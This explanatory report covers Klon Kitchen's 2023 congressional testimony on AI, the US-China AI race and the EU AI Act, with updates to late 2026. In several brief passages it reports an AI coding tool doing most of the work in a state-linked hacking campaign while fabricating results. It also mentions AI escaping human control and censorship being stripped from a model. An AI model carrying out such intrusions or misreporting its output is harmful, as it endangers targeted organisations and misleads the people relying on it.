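# Klon Kitchen's 2023 Testimony to Congress on AI on the Battlefield

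## What was the hearing, and who testified?

On July 18, 2023, Klon Kitchen, a former intelligence officer and a fellow at the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a Washington think tank, told a panel of the US House of Representatives that artificial intelligence was a "national security lifeline" for the United States. He was speaking mainly about the new kind of AI behind ChatGPT and about competition with China. He said that a year earlier he had doubted America would keep its advantage in AI. He now thought the new technology might be shifting the competition back in America's favor, provided the country did not wait for perfect safeguards before acting. The head of a company that sells AI services to the military and a specialist in AI ethics also testified, and the three witnesses largely agreed.

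The new kind of AI, generative AI, learns from large amounts of data and then produces its own content. In his written statement for the hearing, *AI Is a National Security Lifeline*, Kitchen (2023) wrote that this content could include realistic text, images and even music. A large language model is a generative system that learns mainly from text. Another witness, Alexandr Wang, gave the members a rough account of how it works. An algorithm finds patterns in a huge quantity of human writing and emulates them, so that it can answer much as a person might. Wang called this a very simplistic way to look at AI. Among other things, it leaves out the carefully prepared examples from human experts that developers also use in training, which he mentioned later when a member asked him about data.

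OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, almost eight months before the hearing. TIME reported that the sudden spread of such tools had caught Congress off guard, and that lawmakers were now producing a flurry of bills on subjects ranging from data privacy to the government's own use of AI.

### What a hearing of this kind can do

The House Armed Services Committee's Subcommittee on Cyber, Information Technologies, and Innovation (CITI) held the hearing. Mike Gallagher, a Republican from Wisconsin, was its chairman. Ro Khanna, a Democrat whose California district includes part of Silicon Valley, was the ranking member, the senior member from the minority party. According to the official transcript, the House Armed Services Committee's *Man and Machine* (2024), the session ran from 9:00 to 10:31 in room 2118 of the Rayburn House Office Building. According to NTD's *House Armed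 Services Committee Hearing on Artificial Intelligence on the Battlefield* (2023), a notice for the live broadcast, the members wanted to hear what prevented the Department of Defense from adopting AI effectively and safely, what role the Department should play, and what risks it faced from an adversary's AI.

At a hearing like this, members can question people in public, put documents on the record and collect material for later bills and budgets. They cannot change a Pentagon rule there, and a witness from outside the government cannot commit the Pentagon to anything. This hearing was further limited because the House had passed its version of the yearly defense policy bill four days earlier, on July 14, according to House Armed Services Committee Democrats' *FY24 NDAA Resources* (2023). The witnesses' ideas could still be added to that bill during negotiations with the Senate, but otherwise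 they had to wait for the next one.

All three witnesses at the July hearing came from outside the Pentagon, so no official was there to dispute or explain the problems they described with slow purchasing and wasted data. The subcommittee had held an earlier session on AI on March 9, *Defense in a Digital Era* (House Armed Services Committee, 2024). A notice from Gallagher's office on WisPolitics lists the Defense Department's chief information officer and its first chief AI officer among the witnesses that day.

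The House rule quoted in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Truth in Testimony Disclosure Form* has committees ask witnesses for written statements in advance and limit their spoken presentations to brief summaries. At this hearing, each witness had five minutes. Kitchen's written statement begins with the text of his spoken opening, nearly word for word, and then continues for several pages on European technology law, cyberattacks, disinformation and the long-term problems of AI. It also includes a full paragraph on weapons that choose their own targets, a subject he did not mention in his spoken opening.

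The answers to members' questions are a third, looser kind of evidence. Witnesses answer without a script, on subjects the members choose, and each question and its answer must share a five-minute limit. When Representative William Keating, a Massachusetts Democrat, asked whether the country should lower its immigration barriers to attract AI talent, Kitchen replied that immigration policy was outside his expertise, and added only that remaining the preferred home of such talent was essential to national security. Members can also ask for written answers afterwards, though they may not get much. When Keating asked for suggestions for buying AI faster, Wang's printed reply was a single sentence saying that his company was committed to working with the congressman's office and the committee.

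### The members' opening remarks

Gallagher began with house rules, one of which banned acronyms and jargon. He told the witnesses not to assume that he understood them once they got into the finer points of AI, and asked for a discussion that an average American could follow. (At the end he tested them on it, asking each to explain the subject to his 96-year-old grandmother over an old fashioned. Kitchen told her that the technology could protect her grandchildren in the right circumstances, and could endanger them in the wrong hands.)

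Gallagher then turned to the Korean War, citing his reading of the historian David Rees. Rees saw the belief in using machines to save soldiers' lives as central to Western military thought, and he called Korea a horrific illustration of what happens when one side has the firepower and the other the manpower. From this Gallagher drew three possibilities for AI. It might make war more destructive, it might make war less destructive or at least keep American troops further from danger, or the machines might "somehow take power" and go beyond human control. He thought the third possibility had no parallel in the early Cold War.

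Gallagher said he wanted to dig into all three, but the hearing was mostly about a fourth matter, the race with China, and he had set that course. He said the one thing he had become convinced of was that the Chinese Communist Party would use a victory in AI to perfect a totalitarian surveillance state and export the model, while the free world would "at least have the chance of using it for good." This is a modest claim about the West that doesn't depend on American AI being safe, but it makes falling behind look like the worst available outcome. None of the three witnesses questioned it.

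Khanna spoke for about a minute. He said he understood that China was spending almost ten times as large a share of its military budget on AI as the United States. He asked the witnesses how America could keep the lead, what it should invest in, and what standards it needed.

Some of these remarks drew on a conversation from the week before. On July 12, Gallagher and Khanna had joined Elon Musk for a live audio discussion on Twitter, which Musk owned, the same day he unveiled a website for his AI company, xAI. Musk said that China was "on Team Humanity." According to the reporter Anna Edgerton, he had warned senior officials on a recent trip to China that a digital superintelligence could try to take over their country, and he had come away thinking that Beijing wanted to work within an international framework for regulating AI. He acknowledged having "some vested interests in China." Gallagher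 answered that he saw the Communist Party as more on "Team Genocidal Communism," and pointed to the threat to Taiwan and the use of technology to control the Uighurs.

Gallagher brought this up in his opening, saying only that he was not persuaded. Matt Gaetz, a Florida Republican, explained Musk's reasoning that a government that fears losing control to machines has its own reason to cooperate, whatever it thinks of the United States. Gaetz asked Wang whether China saw such an overlap of interests. Wang said that it would be "a stretch" to put the two countries on the same team, because China had used the previous generation of AI, facial recognition, to suppress its own population. This is a fair reason for distrust, but it does not fully answer the argument, since a government can use AI for repression and also fear losing control of it. Gaetz put the question only to Wang, not to Kitchen.

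In March 2023 Musk had joined thousands of others in signing an open letter about AI development. Fox News' *Musk's push to halt AI development makes no sense* quotes its call for AI laboratories "to immediately pause for at least 6 months" the training of systems more advanced than GPT-4, OpenAI's latest model at the time. Mike Rounds, the top Republican on the Senate's AI caucus, objected the same day, saying that China might use the time to advance. Gallagher also opposed a pause. C4ISRNET's *Sluggish procurement stalling Pentagon progress on AI, experts say* (2023) quotes his opening statement that, if Americans want AI to serve good ends and deter conflict, the United States "must not 'pause.'"

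The line about a pause is not in the official transcript, so it is doubtful that Gallagher said it in room 2118. The reporter was probably working from a prepared text that Gallagher did not read in full; his office had published his remarks for the March hearing "as prepared for delivery." Gallagher certainly held the view. *Chairman Gallagher's Virtual Remarks*, a speech he gave to a technology summit in September, contains almost the same passage, this time with the words "we must continue developing this revolutionary technology."

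His choice of documents also suggests this. Before adjourning, he put three articles into the record, none by the people who had asked for a pause: one by Jared Cohen on countries that might tip the geopolitical balance, Wang's essay on how to win an AI war, and "Why AI Will Save the World" by the investor Marc Andreessen, who considers Chinese dominance in AI the greatest risk the technology poses.

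### The three witnesses

Wang spoke first. He was 26, had dropped out of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology at 19, and had founded Scale AI, which prepares the data that AI systems learn from. Much of that work is labeling images and videos by hand, and TIME put the company's labeling workforce at more than 240,000 people, in countries including Kenya, Venezuela and the Philippines. In 2022 the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center had awarded Scale AI a $249 million deal to develop machine-learning platforms. Wang had also twice briefed the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, which Gallagher also chaired.

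Wang mainly argued that the country that builds new technology into its armed forces fastest will win, and that the Pentagon was throwing away the data it needed to do so. His company, Scale AI, sells the remedy for that problem. He was open about the connection, and in the first minute of his testimony he named the Army, the Air Force and the Pentagon's AI office among the company's partners.

That office, the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), came up repeatedly that morning. The Pentagon launched it in 2022 to coordinate the department's scattered work on data and AI. C4ISRNET cites an estimate by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, that the CDAO oversaw close to 700 AI projects. The office has since moved under the department's chief technology officer, according to that officer's testimony in *Military Innovation Hearing*,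 Rev's transcript of a 2026 session.

Haniyeh Mahmoudian was the Global AI Ethicist at DataRobot, a company that sells an AI platform, and she sat on the National AI Advisory Committee. Mahmoudian (2023), in *Testimony of Haniyeh Mahmoudian, Global AI Ethicist*, stressed that she was appearing in her individual capacity and not speaking for DataRobot or the committee. She argued that the military should adopt AI faster, with training and working rules that turn the Pentagon's ethical principles into daily practice. She told Keating that the military was not her area of expertise.

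Kitchen spent more than 15 years as an intelligence officer, working on counterterrorism, weapons proliferation, covert action and cyber operations, with deployments to several combat zones, according to an announcement by Beacon Global Strategies (2023). The announcement does not name his agency, but TIME calls him a former CIA officer. He then became national security adviser to Senator Ben Sasse, a Nebraska Republican, and worked on creating the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, which Congress charged with developing a national strategy for cyberspace. He later joined the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, and then AEI. Gallagher introduced him as someone many on Capitol Hill look to for advice on technology and warfare.

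The hearing record lists Kitchen as a "Nonresident Senior Fellow" at AEI, while the title page of his statement has "Senior Fellow." The first label is more informative, because "nonresident" usually means that a person's main job is elsewhere. The title page also carries a notice that AEI takes no institutional positions and that the views are the author's.

His main job was at Beacon, which advises clients on public policy, government procurement and geopolitical risk. The firm had announced on February 2, 2023 that Kitchen was joining as a managing director to lead its technology policy practice. The Federalist Society's speaker biography, *Klon Kitchen*, describes him as adept at helping technology leaders anticipate and manage geopolitical risks. Part of his testimony covered European rules for American technology companies and limits on what China may buy, and these companies have a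 lot at stake in both.

The transcript identifies Kitchen only by his AEI post, but he may still have disclosed his other job to the members. Beacon had made it public more than five months earlier, and the House asks outside witnesses for a curriculum vitae and a disclosure form, neither of which is reproduced in the transcript. The job also does not show that any client's interest shaped his testimony.

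## Why did Kitchen think the United States could pull ahead of China?

Kitchen asked the subcommittee to assume that an advantage in AI comes down to algorithms, data and hardware. This division is common, and *The Question of Comparative Advantage in Artificial Intelligence*, a policy brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, uses the same three "building blocks." Kitchen said that a year before the hearing he would have given the United States the advantage in algorithms and China the advantage in data, and called hardware a "jump ball" that either side might win. He had since reconsidered all three because of generative AI.

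### Algorithms and hardware

Kitchen considered the United States already ahead in algorithms, which large language models had made more important. He said that America dominated the computer science behind these models and was still where the world's talent wanted to work. Wang agreed, and pointed out that GPT-4 and the transformer, the design that underlies such models, both came from the United States.

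Kitchen's argument about hardware is less clear-cut. His written statement explained that hardware was a "jump ball" because American companies design the most advanced chips, but most of the factories that make them lie "deep within China's sphere of influence," presumably in Taiwan. The export controls of October 2022, which limit the chips and chipmaking tools that China can buy, changed his mind. These rules hurt China, but they don't change where the factories are. If China blockaded Taiwan, American companies would lose their chips too, and Kitchen told Gallagher later that morning that the supply chain had "critical vulnerabilities." So the controls gave him reason to think that China's position had worsened, but not much reason to think that America's had become safer.

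Gallagher admired the controls but asked about a loophole that let Chinese buyers get the second-most-advanced chips. Kitchen answered that the October rules were only a first round, that officials were beginning to tighten them, and that he had "high confidence" government and industry would find the right way forward. Wang sounded more worried, citing reports that ByteDance (TikTok's owner) and other Chinese companies had bought billions of dollars' worth of AI chips that year.

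Kitchen made one specific proposal for going further: "limiting Chinese cloud services would be an excellent next step." Cloud companies rent out computing power over the internet. He may have wanted to keep Chinese cloud providers out of American and allied markets, which is what the words most naturally mean, or to stop Chinese developers from renting, in foreign data centers, the chips they are not allowed to buy. No member asked him which he meant, but the context favors the second reading, because he offered the proposal as an example of how to restrict China's access to advanced chips. AFCEA's *AI*, an account of the hearing from an association for military communications and electronics, also seems to take it that way, since it introduces the quotation with a remark that people anywhere can use technology through the internet.

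### Data

Data was the category in which Kitchen had put China ahead, but he argued that many of the new models learn from the open internet, which makes the Communist Party's private access to its citizens' data less of an advantage. In his spoken opening, but not the written one, he also cited the promise of synthetic data, which AI systems generate. He said it was his "hope" that political fragility, censorship and repression would bias much of the data China collects and hold back its AI. AFCEA printed this remark without the words "It is my hope," so it read as a forecast.

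Wang did make a forecast. While Kitchen thought censorship might spoil the data going into Chinese models, Wang thought Beijing would be reluctant to invest in large language models at all because it could not control their output. This fit poorly with his opening statement, in which he said China had launched more than 79 large language models since 2020.

Khanna then asked both men which data matters for military AI. Kitchen backed well away from his earlier point about data, calling it "in one sense aspirational." He said useful synthetic datasets were not yet available and, when they came, would help the broad economy and only supplement military uses. For tactical uses, he said, the deciding factor would be well-curated data from the armed forces themselves. Wang called the contest for such data a jump ball too, though he thought the Pentagon's 22 terabytes a day gave America the chance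 of a lasting lead. He added that China's surveillance of its own citizens would be of "very limited help" to its military.

That last answer weakens the case for a Chinese data advantage more than anything in Kitchen's opening, and it has little to do with generative AI. Data about shoppers and commuters is the wrong kind for finding a submarine. Jason Matheny had made the general point as director of CSET, arguing that data is not "a general-purpose resource" and that China's large population and lax regulation had promoted a myth of Chinese advantage. If Matheny was right, Kitchen had been too pessimistic a year earlier, and part of the shift he described was a correction to his own estimate.

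Richard McCormick, a Georgia Republican, asked whether Chinese students at American universities were taking the technology home. Kitchen granted that the risk was undeniable, but he cited CSET research showing that the vast majority of foreign research students, including those from China, spend their careers in the West and strengthen it. The risk "pales," he said, beside the data that Americans give away through bulk sales and through apps like TikTok, whose data he said Chinese law opens to the Communist Party. McCormick still suspected "nefarious intent" in Beijing's willingness to let students leave. Kitchen's answer is at least consistent with the rest of his case, since a country that counts talent as its main advantage has a lot to lose by turning students away. His worry about TikTok is harder to reconcile with that case. He and Wang agreed that military systems need military data,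 so the danger from TikTok must mainly involve commercial AI or spying.

### How much more was China spending?

The most discouraging figures at the hearing were about spending. Khanna described a nearly tenfold gap in the share of military budgets going to AI, and Wang gave the shares as 1 to 2 percent for China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) and 0.1 to 0.2 percent for the Pentagon. Wang also said that China was outspending the United States threefold. When Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, asked her question, she combined the two claims, putting China's investment at three times America's or more, and "in some cases 10 times."

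China can devote ten times the American share of its military budget to AI yet spend only about three times as many dollars, because the American budget is about three times as large. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) put US military spending in 2023 at $916 billion, 3.1 times China's, which implies about $295 billion for China. By Wang's percentages, China would spend $3.0 to $5.9 billion a year on AI and the United States $0.9 to $1.8 billion, a ratio of about 3.2. These ranges are wide, so the ratio could be as low as 1.6 or as high as about 6.5.

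In his opening, however, Wang said that China would spend three times as much on AI as the US government. He applied the threefold multiple to the military only later, in reply to McCormick. He based the opening claim on a figure he did not say aloud, $14.75 billion for 2023. According to CGTN's *China's AI market spending to cover 10% of world total in 2023* (2023), this was the market research firm IDC's forecast for spending across China's whole AI industry. Wang had compared a national market with a government budget. That market was not especially large, at about a tenth of the world total.

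In *Harnessed Lightning*, a CSET report, Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy (2021) estimated AI spending by the Chinese military alone, using the PLA's equipment contracts. They found that 343 of 18,354 public contracts from 2020, or 1.9 percent, concerned AI or autonomy. The PLA spends roughly $86 billion a year on equipment, and 1.9 percent of that is $1.6 billion. They offered this figure only as a minimum because the method assumes that AI's share of contracts equals its share of spending, and it misses secret projects and much research. Earlier CSET work, using other documents, had estimated that China spent at most about $2.7 billion on defense-related AI research in 2018.

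Fedasiuk and colleagues cite estimates that the Pentagon spent $0.8 to $1.3 billion on AI in 2020, and another $1.7 to $3.5 billion on unmanned and autonomous systems. Whether China was ahead depends on whether one counts the second sum. More than a third of the Chinese contracts were for intelligent or autonomous vehicles, so leaving out similar American systems makes the comparison lopsided.

| Basis of comparison | China, per year | United States, per year | China as a multiple of the US |
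|---|---|---|---|
| Wang's shares, with SIPRI's totals for 2023 | $3.0–5.9 billion | $0.9–1.8 billion | about 3.2 |
| Fedasiuk and colleagues, Pentagon AI only | $1.6–2.7 billion | $0.8–1.3 billion | about 2 |
| Fedasiuk and colleagues, with US unmanned and autonomous systems | $1.6–2.7 billion | $2.5–4.8 billion | about 0.6 |

CSET itself concluded that Chinese military investment in AI was "roughly equivalent to that of the U.S. military." The real figure could be much higher, since the most expensive projects are probably secret. The Next Web's *Why China's 'military AI budget' is irrelevant* (2019) quotes CSET's analysts as having "low to moderate confidence" in an estimate that China's public spending on AI research was a few billion dollars in 2018. Still, the tenfold figure was the one that was repeated. DefenseScoop reported it as a warning from the witnesses and left out the point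 about the size of the two budgets.

Kitchen stayed out of this argument. McCormick came closer to Kitchen's position when he asked about private investment, which he said China lacked because "they don't have a private industry." Wang agreed that American private investment was enormous, but said it did not determine who would lead in military AI. McCormick was wrong about China, since Fedasiuk and colleagues had found that most of the PLA's AI suppliers were private technology companies founded after 2010.

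### Could AI pay for a stronger military?

Kitchen said the United States had underfunded its military for years, as the strain of supplying Ukraine had shown. He argued that economic growth from AI could help the country get its "economic house in order" and properly fund its national security. He cited a study by the consulting firm McKinsey, which estimated that generative AI could add $2.6 to $4.4 trillion a year to the global economy, or about twice that if one counts AI built into existing software.

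McKinsey's figure is for the whole world, as Kitchen said, and he did not work out how much of it would reach the Pentagon. The United States accounts for about a quarter of the world economy, and a proportional share of McKinsey's estimate would be $650 billion to $1.1 trillion a year. America spent $916 billion on its military in 2023, about 3.4 percent of its economy (SIPRI, 2024). The same percentage of the extra output would be roughly $22 to $37 billion, which would raise the military budget by 2 to 4 percent, or 5 to 8 percent on the doubled estimate.

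This money would help the military, but only modestly. For the military to get much more, Congress would have to give it a larger share of the economy, and Congress could do that without AI. Congress might prefer to use the gains to cut taxes, pay down the national debt or help workers who lose their jobs. China would also gain from a global boom, so the boom would help America compete only if America gained more than China did.

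The timing is also a problem. Kitchen quoted McKinsey's forecast that machines could take over half of people's current work tasks sometime between 2030 and 2060, with 2045 as the midpoint. On that forecast, much of the money would have arrived decades after the shortages he was complaining about. AI has advanced very quickly since his testimony, so the gains may well come sooner.

### Where the competition stands in late 2026

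The United States has the best models in December 2026, as Kitchen hoped. Its lead shrank to very little that summer but has since widened again, at least on some tests.

In March 2026 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, described the top American models as "a step ahead." Its paper, USCC's *Two Loops* (2026), attributes the lead to an advantage in computing power and notes that the gap narrowed dramatically in 2025. After the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, the headline of Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) was typical of the reaction. ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that Chinese models were 6 percent behind in June, after averaging 10 to 15 percent behind over the previous year. By October, China Daily's *China narrowing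 AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at around 3 percent.

Two months later, no Chinese model was in the top ten on the index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis. In *美国大模型为何再度领先？* ("Why are American large models ahead again?"), the AI entrepreneur 祁 (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65, the best models from OpenAI and Google scored 62, and the leading Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, came twelfth with 47. Part of the drop came from the firm's revision of the index in late October, which added real software engineering, scientific tasks and more questions that the firm keeps private. The same Kimi model had ranked fourth on the old version. 祁 thinks the new version is fairer because it measures whether a model can finish hard work on its own.

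Other evidence suggests that public tests understate how far behind the lagging models are. Many leading Chinese models are open-weight, so anyone can download and run them. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, puts open models 4 to 6 months behind the best closed ones on public tests and 8 to 10 months behind on private ones. Epoch AI, a research group, finds an average lag of four months since January 2026 on its own index. These studies compare open models with closed ones, not Chinese models with American ones, but they fit the estimate in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* (Ahmed, 2026) of an American lead of up to nine months. The lead seems to be about four to ten months.

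The American lead can be much wider in a particular skill. In July, NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gave the results of an official British and American test of the Chinese model's hacking ability. Kimi K3 scored 32.2 percent, against an average of 76.2 percent for top American models, according to Shen (2026) in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*.

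Kitchen's scorecard also left out price and popularity, and China has done very well on both. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) quotes the chief technology officer of Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, saying that cheaper models are good enough for many routine tasks and can cost up to 50 times less. According to the venture capital firm Wing's *China's Open-Weight Takeover*, Chinese open-weight models handled about 61 percent of the text passing through OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to many models, by May 2026. That figure leaves out everyone who uses ChatGPT or Claude directly, so it overstates China's share of the whole market. But the direction is clear enough, and The Economist's *AI labs in the US are under threat from cheap Chinese rivals* also found use of Chinese models growing faster. Kitchen had told the hearing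 that open-source AI meant "instant proliferation," but he did not discuss what would happen if China were the country giving it away.

Kitchen was half right about chips. Computing power is still a large part of America's lead, as the USCC paper argues, and Ahmed lists export controls among the reasons for China's lag. But Chinese companies have obtained restricted Nvidia chips through "extensive smuggling networks," according to Axios. An analyst told the German broadcaster DW that the controls had also forced Chinese laboratories to be "more creative and efficient." Rosen reports in *Our AI Race with China* (2026) that Dmitry Alperovitch of the Silverado Policy Accelerator, a think tank, was still urging a House committee to "close the loopholes" in April 2026, nearly three years after Kitchen expressed high confidence. If Kitchen's remark about the cloud referred to renting chips abroad,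 he spotted a real gap early, since Wing describes offshore cloud computing as a Chinese workaround that is only now closing.

Kitchen hoped synthetic data would weaken China's advantage in data, but it may also have helped China catch up in algorithms, a possibility nobody mentioned at the hearing. In distillation, a developer puts huge numbers of questions to a stronger model and trains its own model on the answers. Those answers are synthetic data, and American models produce very good ones. Anthropic has accused Moonshot and other Chinese laboratories of using distillation on a large scale, through millions of exchanges. Distillation is unlikely to fully explain China's progress. Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026) argues that Kimi K3 came too close to the top American models for distillation alone to account for it, and points to Chinese talent and resources. Rosen quotes a recent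 article in which Kitchen warns that China, Russia and North Korea are "extracting what's already available from other AI models."

The hope that censorship would hold China back has fared worst. Rosen describes a study in which European researchers removed the censorship from a model by the Chinese company DeepSeek and found that it then answered freely on every topic Beijing had tried to suppress. In that model, at least, the censorship seems to have been a layer on top of a system that still had the forbidden knowledge. Chinese developers do still have to build and maintain that layer. But neither Ahmed nor 祁 mentions censored data when explaining China's lag. Ahmed blames chips and a crackdown on distillation, and 祁 suspects that American laboratories are pulling away because they now use AI to improve their own AI. Wang's version of the hope, that Beijing would hold back large language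 models because it could not control them, was wrong.

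## What dangers did he name, and did he warn against regulating military AI?

Kitchen expected generative AI to help America's enemies as well as America. In his spoken opening, he named two serious risks: a growing number of cyberattacks and large amounts of false information. In his written statement, he said more about both and added four long-term problems. The only AI law he attacked by name was the European Union's draft AI Act, which did not cover purely military systems. He did not oppose any American rule on military AI, and in a few places he asked for rules.

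### Cyberattacks

In his written statement, Kitchen argued that AI could find and exploit weaknesses in a network faster than defenders could respond. It could also attack many targets at once with few people involved, adjust when a defense blocked it, and write convincing phishing emails, which trick people into giving up passwords. He told the members that generative AI would "soon pour gas on these fires."

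His forecast about speed and automation has held up well. Anthropic reported in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) that hackers it believed to be working for the Chinese state had used its coding tool to target about thirty organizations. The hackers picked the targets and approved the main steps, while the AI did 80 to 90 percent of the work, at times sending several requests a second. They broke into only a few of the targets. The AI also made up some results, including passwords that did not work, so the hackers had to check its output.

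Kitchen also predicted "exponential growth" in attacks, a claim that is harder to confirm. Pat Fallon, a Texas Republican, asked him about ransomware, in which criminals lock a victim's files and demand money. Fallon said that small companies now faced demands of $500,000 or more, up from about $50,000 a few years earlier. Kitchen answered that the war in Ukraine had been limiting ransomware because the Russian government had put many of the gangs to work on its own attacks. He said the surge would return when the war slowed, and that generative AI would make it worse.

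The figures don't fit this explanation very well. Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency payments, reported in 2025 that victims paid a record $1.25 billion in 2023 and about $814 million in 2024. Payments surged while the war continued, then fell as AI tools improved. Payments are an imperfect measure, since they also fall when more victims refuse to pay.

### Disinformation

Kitchen's second worry was that almost anyone could now produce convincing false text, pictures and video at little cost. He thought foreign governments would use AI to study people's interests and beliefs and send each person a tailored message, which would influence elections and wear down trust in democratic institutions.

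The best evidence supports the general worry about AI propaganda more than the worry about tailoring it to individuals. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) had nearly 77,000 people in Britain discuss political issues with 19 language models. Extra training made a model up to 51 percent more persuasive, and better instructions made it up to 27 percent more persuasive. Tailoring the argument to the person mattered much less. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their statements less accurate, a tradeoff a propagandist would probably accept. But the participants had agreed to have a conversation, and the experiment did not test whether a foreign government could get strangers to listen.

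### A more efficient enemy

Elissa Slotkin asked the witnesses what worried them about the military use of AI. Kitchen said the most acute near-term challenge was "a simply more effective and efficient enemy." He did not mention cyberattacks or disinformation. He expected AI to change supply chains and other back-office work first, and quoted a line he attributed to General Pershing, that infantry wins battles but logistics wins wars. Slotkin, who had been watching the Russian army's supply problems in Ukraine, accepted the point but said it was "not a scary thing."

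This was one of his better answers, although it got little discussion. An army that forecasts its need for fuel and spare parts more accurately can fight for longer. It can do this without a breakthrough in robotics, using software much like a large retailer's, and a ban on autonomous weapons would not affect that software.

Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat, asked whether AI would spread like nuclear weapons, which only a few countries have built. Kitchen thought AI would have the same strategic impact but would spread very differently. Private companies were developing most of it for commercial use, and much of the work was open source, so he called it "instant proliferation." Among terrorists and other rogue actors, he was most worried about malicious code. The Washington Times (2023) combined the proliferation point with his reply to Slotkin about logistics, reporting that instantaneous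 proliferation would make America's enemies more effective and efficient. He had made the two points separately, and the one about logistics doesn't depend on open-source AI.

"Instant" is right for any model that a developer releases openly, since nobody can recall the copies. But most of the strongest models are not open, and the gap in hacking ability can be large. In the official British and American test of July 2026, the open Chinese model Kimi K3 scored less than half as much as the top American models. The models that spread instantly are therefore usually somewhat behind the best. Kitchen also told Kim that particular applications would matter more than the underlying technology.

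### The long-term dangers

The written statement lists four long-term challenges. AI may produce more knowledge than people can check or interpret. It may reach correct answers without anyone understanding how. Because it is usually right, people may rely too heavily on its judgment, even in situations its training did not cover. Weapons may identify and attack targets without direct human control.

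The second and third dangers make each other worse. If a system has given an officer good advice a hundred times, but never with a reason he can follow, he has strong grounds to accept its next recommendation and nothing to warn him if it is wrong. Kitchen wanted "clear boundaries for human oversight and intervention," but he did not suggest where to draw them.

He called lethal autonomy perhaps the most contentious of the four. He wrote that the challenge was to find "the appropriate policies, regulations, and safeguards" so that such weapons obey the laws of war. Those laws include distinction, which forbids attacks on civilians, and proportionality, which forbids attacks that would do excessive harm to civilians relative to the military advantage gained. In this passage, his most direct statement about regulating military AI, he did not ask for a ban but assumed that some regulation is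 needed.

Kitchen's list does not include AI escaping human control altogether, the third possibility Gallagher had raised at the start. Others were taking that possibility seriously that month. The Washington Times mentioned that OpenAI, which had said it had no plan for stopping a superintelligent system, was gathering a team to work on controlling one.

The witnesses came closest to this when Khanna asked about artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with roughly the full range of human mental abilities. Musk had told him the week before that it was five to six years away. None of the three witnesses gave a date of their own. Wang replied that AGI was "an ill-defined concept," that current systems struggled even with basic math, and that talk of timelines was often a way to distract from the present. Kitchen agreed with Wang. He expected models to become more capable and to keep showing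 skills that nobody had trained them for, but he called the timeline "aspirational." Mahmoudian used the same word and said "obviously, not in 5 years," though she wanted more money for safety research in the meantime.

Musk's forecast was for between mid-2028 and mid-2029, so it could still turn out wrong, but it no longer looks unusual. The Free Press Journal reported in October 2026 that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, expected AGI within two to three years, almost the same window. According to Digg, his co-founder Shane Legg in November put the chance of "minimal" AGI before 2028 at more than half. Both men work for a company that is trying to build AGI, and they don't mean exactly the same thing by the term. Even so, the witnesses were too sure of themselves. Wang's example became outdated especially quickly, since systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal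 standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad two years after he gave it.

### The attack on the EU's AI Act

When Gaetz asked which alliances mattered most for AI, Kitchen named NATO and the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. He added that the economic partnership with the European Union was also critical but "going in the wrong direction." He returned to this in the second round, when Gallagher asked about countries that might lean toward China.

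The EU's draft AI Act would impose strict requirements on AI systems, especially those it classed as "high-risk." In his written statement, Kitchen called it "overly prescriptive" and thought the cost of compliance would fall hardest on small companies. He cited a letter in which more than 150 European companies warned that the law might drive innovative firms abroad. He also objected to European plans to keep data stored and processed inside the EU.

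Kitchen argued that incompatible AI rules in Europe and America would create a military problem. Private companies, not governments, develop most advanced AI, so allied armed forces will depend on those companies. Incompatible rules would leave the two sides with separate technology industries, and their forces would then have trouble sharing information and using each other's systems. He told Gallagher that military interoperability "is going to be predicated on regulatory interoperability."

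Even in draft, the AI Act did not regulate the armed forces of America's allies. ECNL's *Scope of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act (AIA)* (2022), a paper from a group that works on civil-society law, quotes the European Commission's original proposal, which excluded AI "developed or used exclusively for military purposes." The EU's member governments kept the exclusion in their own version and explicitly added defence and national security, as the European Commission's *Council of EU* notes. The European Parliament adopted its amendments on June 14, 2023, about a month before the hearing, and kept the proposal's introductory passage on military systems almost word for word. That passage is a little narrower than the rule ECNL quotes, because it excludes military AI only where its use falls under the EU's common foreign and security policy.

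The final Act is clearer. According to the text published by the Council of the European Union, it does not apply to AI systems that people sell or use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether a government or a private company is doing the work. The stated reason is that international law is a better framework for regulating the use of lethal force. Systems with both military and civilian uses are more complicated:

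| Example | How the final Act applies |
|---|---|
| An air force orders a target-recognition system for its own use | It does not apply |
| An army uses a language model made for ordinary businesses | It does not apply to the army's use, but the company must comply for its civilian sales |
| A company sells the same image-analysis system to armies and police forces | The company must comply, though the army's use stays exempt |
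| An army's system is later put to work in civilian disaster relief | It applies to the relief work |

So any effect on allied forces has to come indirectly, through companies that also have civilian customers. Compliance costs might cause a European start-up to fail before it sold anything to an army, or an American company might stay out of Europe because complying was too much trouble.

But the second and third steps of Kitchen's argument are weaker than the first. Strict rules don't necessarily conflict with looser ones, since a company can often build one product that satisfies the stricter side. The Act also applies to providers in the same way wherever they are based. Kitchen told Gallagher that the EU seemed to have decided to constrain American technology to build up its own, but the letter he cited came from European companies that thought the law would hurt them. His complaint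 about data storage is stronger, because a rule that keeps data in Europe does separate the two sides. As for the third step, a European army may buy an American system for military use even if the maker never offers it to European civilians. The army's ability to share data with American forces then depends much more on military standards and secrecy rules than on the AI Act.

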